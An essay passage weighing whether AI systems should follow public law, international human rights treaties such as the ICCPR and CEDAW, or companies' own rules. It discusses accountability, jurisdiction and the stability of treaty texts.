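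Douek and Dvoskin give good reasons not to treat a company's interpretation of human rights law as the law itself, but they don't show that companies should avoid the language of human rights. A company has to use some rules, and if it publicly adopts the ICCPR, its critics can cite the covenant against it, as the signatories of Charter 77 did against the Czechoslovak government.

### Whether public law is better than company rules

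One argument for using public law in AI doesn't require worldwide consent. Kolt and colleagues, including Gabriel, argue that law has a better claim to guide AI systems than rules that companies write for themselves. In a democracy under the rule of law, legislators make law in public, answer to voters, and can change the law when circumstances change. Courts explain their decisions, building a detailed record of how general words apply to particular cases. Companies usually write their rules with little public input. Kolt and colleagues regard obeying the law as a minimum for AI systems and expect other alignment methods to supplement it.

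Human rights treaties have only some of these advantages. They are open to scrutiny because the UN publishes the texts, the reservations, much of the drafting history and the committees' reasons. But their accountability to voters is weaker, since many of the governments that joined were not democratic and no electorate can repeal the ICCPR. There are also fewer decided cases than in national law, and governments rarely amend the treaties, so their meaning changes mostly through the committees' non-binding interpretations.

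National law would fit the argument better, but a chatbot serves many countries. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates for the country whose law should apply, including where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer is based and where the people it affects live. A filter that followed local law would classify a parent smacking a child as unlawful in Thailand and lawful in Singapore.

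Local law can also be terrible. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system would refuse to follow laws that support slavery or genocide, and they suggest universal human rights as one possible guide where national law is unjust. An AI tutor that obeyed the Taliban's rules might have to turn away teenage girls. A company that taught them anyway could point out that CEDAW still binds Afghanistan, and it would have an excellent moral case. But it could not claim that the Taliban had agreed, and its reason for relying on the treaty would be that the treaty is right about girls' education.

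One clear advantage of treaties over company rules is that no company can rewrite them. Anthropic replaced its list of principles in under three years, as it was entitled to do, but the text of the ICCPR has not changed since 1966. A user in Manila who disputes a chatbot's answer about torture can look up the convention's definition, see which governments have objected to it or narrowed it, and check whether the company has changed the wording without saying so.
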